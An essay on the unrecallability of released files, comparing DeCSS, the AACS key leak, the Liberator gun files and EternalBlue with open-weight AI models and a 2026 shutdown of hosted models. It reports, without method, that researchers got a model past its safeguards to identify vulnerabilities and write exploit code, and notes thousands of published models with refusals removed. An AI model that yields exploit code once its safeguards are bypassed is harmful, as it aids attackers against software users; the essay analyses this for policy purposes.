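# Leaked exploits, banned gun files and DeCSS as precedents for AI models that cannot be recalled

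## Why a published file cannot be recalled

Everyone who downloads a file from the internet gets a complete copy that they can easily pass on. The publisher may later remove the file from the original site, by choice or because of a court order, but the copies remain on other people's disks. This hardly matters for most files, but it becomes a matter of public policy when a file helps people do harm, as some of the artificial intelligence (AI) models that developers now offer for download may do.

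Governments, courts and companies have faced this problem before, and three cases are documented well enough to learn from. DeCSS, a small program that appeared in 1999, removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios went to court to get it off the web, and people who objected to the lawsuits put up more copies. In 2013 an American group, Defense Distributed, put files online that let anyone with a suitable 3D printer make the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. Within days the US State Department ordered the group to take the files down, saying that publishing them might count as exporting arms without a licence. The US National Security Agency wrote EternalBlue, an exploit (a working program that uses a vulnerability, or flaw, in other software), to break into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had already issued a patch, an update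 that removes the flaw, but in May the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread through machines whose owners had not installed the patch.

### Takedown and recall

A takedown removes a file from a particular site or host but leaves other copies in place, including mirrors, which are copies put online by someone other than the first publisher. Recall means getting back or disabling every copy of something already released. The word comes from physical goods, where recall is achievable. A carmaker can recall a car model because it knows roughly how many it sold, the cars carry serial numbers, most owners want the repair, and no owner can turn one car into a thousand. None of these conditions holds for a file on the open web.

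For an AI model, the published file contains the weights, the numbers that training produces and that suitable software loads to run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says such models have "no undo button". It distinguishes them from fully open-source models, because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and some of the code. Someone rebuilding the model from scratch would miss that material. But keeping it back does not make the model easier to recall, because anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model without the training data.

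By contrast, the provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, because users reach it only through the provider's servers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he says, and others let you take it home. A company that hosts its model can also watch for misuse and ban accounts.

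People who download a model also alter it, which makes it harder to say what counts as a copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that others may modify, repackage or redistribute a model before a business obtains it, and that the original developer cannot control every copy or later modification. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public library of such files, under a search term for versions whose makers have removed the trained refusals. That count includes near-duplicates and small models with limited capabilities, but each altered version is a different file from the one the developer published, so a search for exact matches of the original would miss it.

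### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Hosted models can be recalled, and two of the world's most capable models were in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

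On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department to suspend all access by foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign staff (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this took hours, and calls the practical effect a global kill switch.

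The outage is usually said to have lasted 18 days, the figure that R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a commentary arguing against restricting open models, gives for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That is how long the export controls lasted, from 12 to 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 sooner, after a government approval on 26 June; Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the Commerce Secretary's letter allowing this. During the outage, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company could therefore repair the model as well as withdraw it, and no user could keep running the old version.

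If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same directive would have led to a takedown. The company could have deleted the files from its own site and asked Hugging Face to do the same, but copies downloaded in those three days would have kept working. On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu did release a model, GLM 5.2, with open weights. Anyone who downloaded it can run it without a connection to Zhipu, so even an order that Zhipu fully obeyed would not affect those copies.

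Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export rules the department used exempt software already in wide circulation. It also finds it a considerable stretch to treat a user's exchange with a hosted model as a release of the model's technology, since the user never sees the weights. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Whether or not the order was lawful, it worked because Anthropic still held the model it was told to switch off.

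Even here, users kept the answers they had received between 9 and 12 June. A developer can train another model on a large enough collection of such answers, a process called distillation. Three days is not long to collect them, but users of a model that has been on sale for a year will have many more.

### The arithmetic of surviving copies

Suppose *n* people each hold a copy of a file and are asked to delete it, and each does so with probability *p*. The expected number of surviving copies is *n*(1 − *p*). If the holders act independently, the chance that no copy survives is *p*ⁿ.

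If there are 10,000 holders and *p* = 0.999, a far higher rate of compliance than strangers on the internet are likely to show, the expected number of surviving copies is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that no copy survives is 0.999^10,000, about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000. With only 1,000 holders it would be about 37%, so a publisher who changes his mind within the first hour has a chance that he will not have the next day. For even odds of complete deletion among 10,000 holders, each holder's probability of failing to delete could be no more than about 1 in 14,000.

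Deletions may not be independent, and the dependence can make complete deletion either more or less likely. If one switch controls all 10,000 copies and works with probability 0.999, the expected number of survivors is still ten (0.001 × 10,000), but the chance that none survives is 99.9%. A hosted model comes close to this case. If instead 9,990 holders are certain to comply and ten are certain not to, the average deletion rate is still 0.999, but the chance of complete deletion is zero. Public releases of contested files are probably closer to this second case, because the people who most want the file are the least likely to give it up, and some of them keep backups.

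It matters little whether one copy survives or ten, provided that the holder is willing to share. If everyone with a copy passes it to one new person each day, a single copy becomes 16,384 in two weeks. A copy on a forgotten disk does not spread, but outsiders cannot tell that disk from one whose owner is waiting for attention to fade. Nobody could therefore certify that a recall had succeeded, even if it had.

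### From a file to harm

A surviving copy causes harm only if someone has it, has the means to use it, finds a vulnerable target, and is willing to act. The usual responses to a dangerous release address different conditions on this list.

| Link | Response that works on it | What the response leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the file | Takedown | Mirrors and private copies |
| The means to use it | Control of parts, machines or services | The file, and means that people already own |
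| An open target | Patch, or other protection | The file, and every target without the protection |
| Someone willing to act | Prosecution, and the fear of it | The file, and offenders whom nobody can trace |

An invented example shows how the links combine. If 1,000 people want to use a file to do damage, 90% of them can find a copy, half of those have the means, and one in five of the remainder finds an open target, the result is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 90 harmful acts. A takedown campaign that cuts the share who find the file to 80% lowers the total to 80. A patch that closes nine in ten targets lowers it from 90 to 9. The calculation treats the links as independent, which makes every response look somewhat more effective than it would be, since a person determined enough to find a mirror may also be determined enough to get round a shortage of parts. Deleting 99.9% of copies may cut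 harm by far less than 99.9%, because harm depends on how many would-be users can still find a copy.

The law may still be able to control a part, machine, service or supplier that a user of the file needs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For weights, the obvious candidate is computing power, but models differ greatly in size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times as large as others. A control on large computers would therefore restrict use of the largest models but barely affect the smallest.

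Prosecution depends on finding the offender. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Licence terms offer weaker protection than prosecution. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence expressly forbade it.

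### What would count as evidence

Authorities and companies tend to report how many links or accounts they removed, but those counts measure effort, not prevented harm. The harm a response prevented is the harm that would have occurred without it minus the harm that did occur. Nobody observes the harm that would have occurred, so estimating it requires a comparison. Good comparisons set patched machines beside similar unpatched ones, or places that adopted a rule beside similar places that did not, over the same months. A before-and-after count is weaker because interest in a new exploit or gun design may fade by itself.

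The comparison must also account for substitutes. If people who lose access to one tool do the same damage with another, even complete removal of the first prevents no harm. The related term for a release is marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do by other means.

The shutdown of June 2026 succeeded completely as a recall, but by this test its effect on harm is uncertain. In Rozenshtein's account of the dispute, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the Amazon finding as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that no directive could have switched off. If that is right, the outage prevented very little of the particular harm that prompted it. But the claim comes from the company that lost its product,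 and it covers only the flaws in one report, not everything a person might have got out of Fable 5 with the safeguards down. R Street Institute goes further and holds that restricting one model never contains the capability. It cites two security firms that used older open-weight models to get results comparable to those of an earlier Mythos model. Those results are evidence about finding flaws and don't show how many attackers would have gone to the same trouble.

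The sudden removal also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies who had been relying on the models, Axios reports. Defenders who lose a tool for eighteen days may leave security holes open that they would otherwise have closed. A fair estimate of the shutdown's benefit should subtract that harm from whatever harm the shutdown prevented.

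## DeCSS and the attempt to remove a DVD decryption program

American film studios began selling films on DVD in early 1997 and encrypted nearly all of them. Because DVDs are digital, a copy of a copy looks as good as the original, unlike a copy of a videotape. Two Japanese electronics companies, Matsushita and Toshiba, developed the encryption, called the Content Scramble System (CSS). An industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), later took over licensing CSS to the makers of players, who had to keep the keys secret and could not build a machine that made copies. Kaplan (2000), the federal judge who tried the studios' case against the people who published DeCSS, gives this history in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*.

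### How one key opened every disc

CSS used three kinds of key. A player key unlocked the disc key, the disc key unlocked the title key, and the title key unlocked the film. Stevenson's *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999) reports that each disc carried 409 encrypted copies of its disc key, one for each possible player key. A player held a small set of player keys. It tried them on the matching copies, checked the result against a test value on the disc, and then decrypted the title key and, with it, the film.

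This let a disc from any studio play on a machine of any licensed brand. It also meant that anyone who obtained one player's key could decrypt every DVD, a weakness that Schneier (1999) immediately pointed out in *DVD Encryption Broken*. The people behind DeCSS got their key from XingDVD, a software player for personal computers. Its maker, a subsidiary of RealNetworks, had failed to encrypt the key. Tech Insider's *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch*, a copy of a Wired article from November 1999, quotes one of them saying that this made the job "very easy".

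The designers of CSS had planned for leaked player keys by letting the studios leave the matching entry off future discs. The studios did this with the Xing key, according to a declaration by the computer scientist Touretzky (2001) for one of the DVD lawsuits, and people who had bought the Xing player could no longer watch new films on it. But nobody could change a disc once it was pressed, so every disc already sold still opened with the Xing key. Other keys were also in circulation, and The Register (1999) reported the group's claim to have found more than 170 of them.

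The cipher was weak as well. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and Stevenson attributes the short length to US export rules of the time. He found shortcuts that cut the search for a disc key to about 2²⁵ steps, or 34 million, which an ordinary PC completed in under 18 seconds. At that rate, trying every key would have taken 18 × 2¹⁵ seconds, just under a week. His method used no player key, so new discs would still have opened even if the studios had excluded every stolen key.

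The studios could have closed the hole only by adopting a new cipher, which existing players could not have read. Hardware players stored their keys in a chip, and in 1999 they had no internet connection through which the maker could send new ones. Gold, Baumgarten and colleagues, in *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief Concerning Remedy and Defendants' First Amendment Defense*, argued for the studios that abandoning CSS would instantly make millions of players and discs obsolete. Kaplan compared the release of DeCSS to a newspaper printing the combination of a bank vault, and added that a bank can reset its lock far more cheaply than the studios could replace CSS. By August 2000 the studios had issued over 4,000 films on DVD in the United States, and they kept adding more than 40 titles a month under the broken system. The exposed population, meaning everything the released program could still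 harm, therefore kept growing after the release.

### From a web page in Norway to a ban on links

Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms worked out the CSS method and keys in late September 1999. Johansen put the finished program on his web page and told a mailing list about it. Other programmers soon worked on the same problem. By 28 October one of them had posted code that played encrypted DVDs on Linux, according to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*, and the news reached the press at the start of November.

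The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), noticed DeCSS in October and wrote to the operators of sites that carried it. Some took it down. In late December the DVD CCA sued in California and asked for an immediate restraining order, which the judge refused. Postings then rose sharply. Gold and colleagues later reminded Kaplan of this rise and took it as proof that a court's refusal encourages people to publish, though many people had also learned of the program from the lawsuit.

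On 14 January 2000, eight studios sued in New York under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids offering the public any technology designed mainly to get round the access controls on copyrighted works. The best-known defendant was Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, whose website had offered DeCSS since November. The other two, Roman Kazan and Shawn Reimerdes, settled that spring and promised not to post or link to the program, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2009).

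Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction against posting DeCSS on 20 January. Corley removed the file but kept his list of links to mirrors. He called this "electronic civil disobedience", and the site urged readers worldwide to put up copies. By July the list had grown to nearly 500 links. Kaplan accepted that this did not violate his order, which covered only posting, but he considered it "a studied effort to defeat the purpose" of the order.

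Kaplan's final judgment of 17 August 2000 forbade the links too. Many ordinary pages might link to a site that happens to contain DeCSS, so he set a demanding test. The studios had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the person responsible for a link knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link up to spread the program. The studios proved all three against Corley. Kaplan thought banning links to American sites would do little, since the studios could sue those sites directly, and he expected the order to matter mainly for links to foreign sites that the studios could not reach. The appeals court upheld his judgment on 28 November 2001 and rejected the defendants' free-speech objections.

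### Was the order pointless?

The defendants told Kaplan that DeCSS was already all over the internet, and that an order would be like locking the barn door after the horse had gone. He admitted that the possibility of acting too late troubled him.

Nobody had a good count of the copies. The defence expert Andrew Appel looked through 100 to 200 sites from a search for "DeCSS" and estimated that 20% to 30% of them, or 20 to 60 sites, offered the program. The rest only discussed it or used the same letters for something else. The studios' expert found between five and ten sites with the source code and one with the ready-to-run program. Corley's list of sites was far longer. He testified that his staff checked each site before adding it, but some had presumably gone dead since.

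The studios' head of anti-piracy work testified that by mid-May 2000, about 60% of the sites that had posted or linked to DeCSS had stopped after letters backed by the January injunction. The figure comes from the side that wanted the order, but there is no strong reason to doubt that frightened site owners complied. The other 40% still left many sources for the program, and a visitor needed only one. Meanwhile, Corley's readers were putting up replacements.

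Kaplan issued the order even though he found that hundreds of sites claimed to offer the program. He reasoned that if he refused, future defendants would have an incentive to get others to publish the same file and then plead that the court could no longer help, as these defendants had done. A court order also deals with the parties before the court, so other people's conduct was no defence, just as an approaching wildfire is no defence for someone about to burn a neighbour's pasture. Every day that a busy site offered DeCSS, or led visitors to it, somebody who did not yet have the program might get it. He also hoped that the decision would warn others.

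This is a persuasive reason for holding Corley responsible, but a weaker reason to expect fewer copied films. The order could prevent harm only by stopping people who would have got DeCSS through *2600*, would have used it to copy films, and would not have found it through a search engine instead. Kaplan's own comparison with disease supports this doubt. He wrote that a pirate printing press is like a poisoned well, because closing it ends the outbreak, whereas a program like DeCSS passes from person to person, and finding the first case "accomplishes nothing". He used the comparison to argue that the law must be able to stop such programs from spreading in the first place, but DeCSS had already been spreading for ten months by the time of his final order.

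Courts sometimes accept that it is too late to act. In 1998 the same New York court declined to halt sales of an album with a disputed credit because most copies had already gone out. Gold and colleagues argued that the decision did not apply because it concerned only a temporary order. They added that, apart from cases where the event was already over, such as an election, they had found none in which a court refused relief because other people were also breaking the law.

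Programmers also kept shortening the program. After the ruling, two programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a version in seven lines of code, and critics of the studios put it in their e-mail signatures, according to Linux Today's *Descramble That DVD in 7 Lines*. At the trial, Touretzky had shown that source code, machine code and a plain English description could all convey the same method, and he conceded that an order against the code alone was therefore either too broad or too narrow. A large AI model cannot be reduced to a few lines. Its weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes, too much to memorise or print on a T-shirt, so fewer people may be able to host a mirror.

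### California and Norway

The defendants in the California case, *DVD CCA v. Bunner*, won with their argument about surviving copies. The DVD CCA had sued Andrew Bunner and others for revealing a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in January 2000. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that free-speech law did not rule out such an order if the trade secret was valid, and sent the case back to the Court of Appeal. In February 2004 that court overturned the injunction because many people already had DeCSS by the time Bunner posted it, and the DVD CCA had not shown that there was still a secret to protect.

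So the spread of copies made no difference under the DMCA, which prohibits the act of offering the program. It did defeat the trade-secret claim, because trade-secret law protects information only while it is secret. The owner of a secret can still sue whoever first disclosed it, but cannot expect a court to keep stopping strangers from repeating what has become common knowledge. An AI developer whose weights leaked would have the same difficulty if it relied on trade-secret law alone.

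Johansen was outside the reach of both American courts. Norwegian police searched his home in January 2000, and prosecutors later charged him under a provision against breaking into protected data. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeals court acquitted him again that December. The judges held that someone who has bought a DVD is entitled to the film on it and may use an unapproved program to watch it. Kaplan had been much less sympathetic. Johansen told him that he wanted a DVD player for Linux, but Kaplan did not believe this was his only purpose, because DeCSS ran on Windows and Johansen knew that anyone could copy the files it produced.

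A conviction would have punished the program's author without removing the existing copies. Schneier had predicted this in November 1999, when he wrote that unless every country forbids this kind of work, somebody will be able to do it somewhere, and everyone else can then use that person's program.

### The effect on copying and sales

The studios conceded at trial that they had no direct evidence that any particular person had decrypted a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet. They relied instead on a demonstration. Their expert decrypted a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes, compressed it to the size of a CD with a free program called DivX, and spent another 10 to 20 hours resynchronizing the sound and picture. An assistant then traded it to a stranger in a chat room for *The Matrix*, an exchange that took about six hours. Separately, an MPAA investigator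 had downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs, and one website listed 650 titles as available, though nobody had checked more than a few of them.

Kaplan considered the timing important because advertisements for decrypted films first appeared in large numbers in late 1999, just after DeCSS. But fast connections and better compression were arriving in the same months, so the timing alone does not establish that DeCSS was the cause. Other decryption programs also existed, although Kaplan found DeCSS the best of them. He did not estimate how many of the copies came from DeCSS. Instead, he applied an old rule for cases in which several wrongdoers could each have caused an injury. He required the defendants to show that DeCSS was not responsible, and they could not.

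Later evidence suggests that DVD decryption accounted for a small part of unauthorized film copying, at least for new films. In 2003 Simon Byers, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues searched file-sharing networks for recent popular films and examined 285 copies. Industry insiders, such as reviewers and studio staff, appeared to have leaked about 77% of them. Of the films that had already come out on DVD, only 5% had first appeared online after the DVD went on sale. People who wanted a free copy of a film therefore usually had an alternative to DeCSS, often before the DVD went on sale. The study does not cover the copying of rented discs at home, which leaves no trace on a network.

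American spending on DVDs kept rising until about the mid-2000s, which counts against the studios' worst fear, that the release of DeCSS would destroy confidence in the format. The rise does not show that DeCSS was harmless, because millions of households were buying their first player and would have bought discs anyway. Sales later fell during a recession, as online video was arriving, and no one could reasonably attribute a share of that fall to a program from 1999.

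The law had a much clearer effect on companies. 321 Studios, a Missouri firm, sold a DVD-copying program in ordinary shops and, by its own account, sold about a million copies. In February 2004 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the program violated the DMCA and gave the company a week to stop. It tried selling a version that couldn't decrypt DVDs, but buyers could add decryption with a free program from elsewhere. The company closed that August. In 2009 another judge in the same court blocked RealDVD, a copying program from RealNetworks, whose subsidiary had left the Xing key exposed.

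Schneier had also predicted that legal threats would keep such tools out of mainstream software while hacker sites went on carrying them. The free decryption library libdvdcss became the usual way to watch DVDs on Linux, but many versions of Linux left it out of their standard installation, so users had to download it themselves. The extra step probably put off some people with little interest, but it would hardly have stopped anyone who meant to copy films in bulk. Courts have some hold over a company because it has bank accounts, shops that stock its product and a reputation to protect. A similar order against an AI model would reach firms that sell or host the banned model long before it reached somebody running a copy at home.

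### AACS and the number that leaked in 2007

The industry designed the copy protection for the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, on the assumption that some keys would leak. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), published in 2005, uses 128-bit keys, which are too numerous to find by trying each one. Each disc carries a table from which a licensed player computes the key to that disc. When a player's keys leak, the licensing body puts a new table on later discs, and the compromised player computes the wrong key for those discs.

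CSS could also leave a key off new discs, but it had only 409 slots, and cutting off one of them disabled every player that depended on it. AACS places the players at the ends of a branching tree and gives each its own set of keys. One entry in the table can then serve all the players on a branch except those on a smaller branch within it. Excluding *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries, however many players exist, so excluding 1,000 takes fewer than 2,000 entries. Software players on PCs can also receive new keys in an update, so this time the industry had something close to a patch.

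The keys leaked anyway, in much the same way as in 1999. A software player has to hold the keys in the computer's memory while a film runs, and in January 2007 people began finding the keys to individual films there. On 11 February a member of an online forum found a more general key. The industry had not yet excluded any player, so the tables on existing discs all led to this same intermediate key. With some data read from the disc, it could decrypt every film released up to then.

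In April the licensing body sent legal notices to websites that displayed the number. One recipient was Digg, a site where users voted news stories up or down, and on 1 May it began deleting posts. Its users responded by filling the front page with the number, and that night Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting them. Google's count of pages containing the number rose from under 10,000 to about 300,000 by the next morning. Search counts are crude, as Appel had explained in the DeCSS trial, where most of the hits were pages that only mentioned the program. That objection had less force in 2007, because the secret was only 32 characters long and any page that quoted it in full contained a working copy.

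Meanwhile, the licensing body withdrew the keys of the affected software players, and their users had to install an update to watch new releases. Discs with the new table were due in shops on 22 May, 100 days after the number first appeared. On 17 May it was reported that someone had extracted the replacement key from a preview disc of the *Matrix* films, and within a week a key that proved to be the right one was on a public blog. Withdrawing keys protects new discs only until attackers find the next key, and this time they found it before the discs reached the shops. The change did not protect discs sold before it, and the number from February still opens them.

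## The 2013 order against 3D-printed gun files and the designs that followed

The film studios mostly pursued people who had shared a program written by someone else. In May 2013, the US State Department instead wrote to the original publisher of a set of gun files within three days of their release. He took the files down as soon as he received the letter, but copies stayed online.

The publisher, Cody Wilson, was a 25-year-old law student at the University of Texas. He ran Defense Distributed, which gave away designs for guns and gun parts that people could make on a 3D printer, a machine that builds objects, usually in plastic, from a computer file. Its first complete gun was the Liberator, a single-shot pistol. Dass, in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, counts 16 parts, 15 of them printed. Police forces that tested the pistol judged that it could kill. It was also fragile, and Macpherson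 (2013), in *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay*, reported that it had blown to pieces when firing a larger rifle bullet.

### From release to takedown

Defense Distributed released the files on Monday 6 May, according to a Forbes report quoted in Reason's *Remove 3D Gun Plans, Demands State Department*. The State Department dated its letter 8 May, and Wilson received it the next day. Gizmodo published the letter in full.

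Glenn Smith, who headed the enforcement division of the department's arms-export office, wrote that the group "may have released" controlled technical data without permission. Under the rules then, disclosing such data to a foreigner counted as an export even within the United States, so the department regarded posting a file on an open website as exporting it. Smith gave the group three weeks to apply for a ruling on ten items. Until it had the rulings, the group was to treat all ten as controlled and remove them from public access "immediately".

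The ten items included the Liberator, a rifle sight, a silencer adapter and an anti-tank warhead. The list left out the printed AR-15 rifle receiver that the group had published earlier, although Smith also told the group to review the rest of its files. The receiver is the body of the rifle, to which the other parts attach, and the only part that US federal law treats as a firearm. Guns with printed receivers or frames later appeared in far more police cases than fully printed pistols like the Liberator.

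The letter was politely worded but backed by severe penalties. Wilson's group later sued, and Judge Jones described the penalties in her dissent from the Fifth Circuit appeals court's 2016 ruling in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*. Fines could exceed a million dollars, and a deliberate violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. She added that the department had never enforced these controls against files on the internet in the nearly forty years they had existed.

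Wilson gave in at once, two months after he had promised "no takedowns, ever" in the video that launched his website, as Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun* pointed out. "We have to comply," he told Forbes, in remarks that Motherboard reprinted. The department had asked for something close to a recall, but Wilson doubted that anyone could end all public access to the files and agreed only to clear his own servers. "I mean, we win," he told Popular Science. Many people had downloaded the files through Mega, a hosting service in New Zealand, and others had put copies on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

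### The count of 100,000 downloads

The best-known download count for the Liberator came from its publisher, Defense Distributed. Haroon Khalid, a developer working with the group, told Forbes that people had downloaded the gun about 100,000 times in two days, according to Reason's *3-D Printed Gun's Blueprints Downloaded 100,000 Times Already*. That was ten times the figure for any of the group's earlier files.

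The group's download count is plausible, though it deserves some suspicion because a large number helped Wilson's argument that no government could stop the files. International Business Times reported 540,000 visitors to the site in two days, so fewer than one in five would have had to download the gun, but the visitor number presumably came from the group as well. The true spread may have been wider, since the group could not count copies downloaded from The Pirate Bay.

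The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many people had the file, and a worse one of how many guns were printed. One person may download a file twice, and journalists, police officers and curious people all add to the total. A desktop 3D printer cost about as much as an expensive laptop in 2013, so most people who had the file probably couldn't print it. Business Insider ignored all this in its headline, *There's Potentially 100,000 People Now Printing Out Their Own Handguns*. Motherboard saw no sign that people were printing the gun at all. The figure grew as it was repeated, and by 2016 Judge Jones wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of downloads.

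The exact number of downloads hardly matters for recall, because even if 99.9% of 100,000 holders had deleted the file, about 100 copies would have survived. The download count is also almost useless as a measure of harm, because nobody knows what share of the downloaders made a gun.

### What the order achieved

The order mainly affected files that had not yet been published. In September 2016, according to the Fifth Circuit, Defense Distributed had posted no new files since the letter, although it had more ready. These included files for the Ghost Gunner, a computer-controlled milling machine the group sold that could make metal AR-15 receivers without serial numbers. The department did not restrict the machine itself. Lawfare reports that the department took nearly two years to rule on the group's first applications and decided that six of the original files were subject to export control.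 The department settled the group's lawsuit in 2018, but litigation with the states continued. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to hear its dispute with New Jersey.

The Fifth Circuit's majority refused to let Defense Distributed publish new files during its lawsuit because the files could not be recalled. The judges reasoned that a mistaken refusal would cost the group its freedom to publish for a few years, while files released by mistake "would remain online essentially forever". As proof, they pointed to the Liberator files, which were still on The Pirate Bay after three years. The DeCSS defendants had cited surviving copies as a reason to leave them alone, but the Fifth Circuit treated such copies as a reason to stop the next release, since "the bulk of the potential harm has not yet been done".

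This reasoning would apply to an AI developer with one model already public and a stronger one nearly finished. A government order could still prevent the release of the stronger model, which may well be more dangerous.

Such a delay helps only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Judge Jones thought the information was already easy to find, and Wilson had said in 2013 that files for making metal gun parts were all over the internet. The majority replied that the ability to make untraceable guns "with virtually no technical skill" was not yet widespread. That was probably right in 2016, but the order did not stop other designers from working on the problem.

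Private companies also put pressure on Defense Distributed. McKeever (2013), in *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, reports that JP Morgan Chase closed the bank account of the group's affiliated file-hosting site that July and that PayPal suspended an account used for fundraising. The group was vulnerable in the same way as 321 Studios, the firm that sold DVD-copying software.

The order also brought publicity. McKeever thought the letter might have slowed downloads from Wilson's own site for a while, but the attention had inspired numerous imitators. The Liberator became one of the most popular files in The Pirate Bay's 3D-printing category, and users there jeered at the government's attempt to block it. When a judge tried to halt publication again in 2018, activists rushed to share the files. They claimed more than 100,000 hits on one of their sites, according to a Washington Times report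 reproduced by the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group.

But the letter cannot have caused the first 100,000 downloads, because they came before Wilson received it. Forbes, CNN, NBC and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the gun, and the group's video had nearly three million views within a week. We cannot tell how many downloads the letter added without a count of Pirate Bay downloads before and after it. The order probably made little difference to how many people got the Liberator, but it delayed the group's later files by several years.

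### From the Liberator to the FGC-9

The Outline's retrospective *The 3D printed gun scare never actualized* reports that a Homeland Security memo warned at the time that restricting access to printed guns "may be impossible". Anyone could still download the Liberator, but few criminals had a reason to want it. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules* said in 2016 that it was not, "by any metric, a good gun".

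Later designers got better results by abandoning the all-plastic gun. Many printed only the frame or receiver and fitted it with a factory-made barrel and other working parts. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, explain that US law requires manufacturers to put a serial number on the frame or receiver but on no other component, and that sales of the other parts are uncontrolled. Someone who prints the one regulated part can therefore assemble a gun that performs about as well as a factory model without the authorities knowing.

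In Germany and Switzerland, the law also treats the barrel and the breech as essential parts that need serial numbers, so a builder who prints the frame still needs other regulated parts. Hybrid designs avoid this by combining printed parts with ordinary metal goods that no gun law covers. They are stronger and more reliable than the Liberator, and some fire repeatedly.

The best-known hybrid, the FGC-9, came out in 2020. Its main designer was Jacob Duygu, a German national of Kurdish heritage who called himself JStark1809 online. "FGC" abbreviates an obscene dismissal of gun control. The NZ Herald reports that Duygu wanted to own a gun without a German licence and to let people in other countries with strict laws do the same. 3Dnatives' *The 3D Printed Gun* says that none of the gun's parts is regulated, and cites a New York Times finding that it had been used in at least 15 countries. Armament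 Research Services' *FGC-9 3D-printed firearm seized in Western Australia* called the FGC-9 arguably the most capable homemade firearm then available.

The types of gun seized vary with each region's laws. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that most guns with printed frames and factory parts were seized in the United States, while hybrids made up the majority in Europe and Oceania. The European rules on barrels kept the American type rare there, but Duygu could tell from them which parts his design had to do without.

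Avoiding regulated parts does not make the gun easy to build. In *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns*, Dass (2025) estimates that an illegal gun costs about £5,000 in Europe and a printed one a few hundred pounds at most, but stresses that the result depends heavily on the maker's skill. Dass also reports that a 17-year-old in Singapore who planned attacks on mosques rejected a suggestion to print a gun because of "cost and technical issues".

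### Designers without a publisher

Defense Distributed had a website, a US address to which the department could send a letter, and a leader who used his own name. The people who took over most of the design work shared no leader, website or address. Slashdot's *3D-Printed Guns Are Back, and This Time They Are Unstoppable* quotes a 2019 Wired report on an American network with no headquarters, trademarks or real leader. A member who called himself Ivan the Troll said he knew of at least 100 people actively developing printed guns and claimed that thousands took part, but outsiders could not check either number.

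The New Republic identifies Ivan as a designer in Deterrence Dispensed, the most prominent of the new groups. In *Understanding the 3D-printed Guns Movement*, Rajan Basra, who studies extremism at King's College London, credits Duygu with creating the group. 3Dnatives says that gun activists formed it after a federal judge in Seattle blocked Defense Distributed's website again. If that is right, the legal action against Defense Distributed helped to create a group that had no publisher to sue. But a similar group would probably have appeared anyway, because printers were getting cheaper and more hobbyists were becoming interested in the subject.

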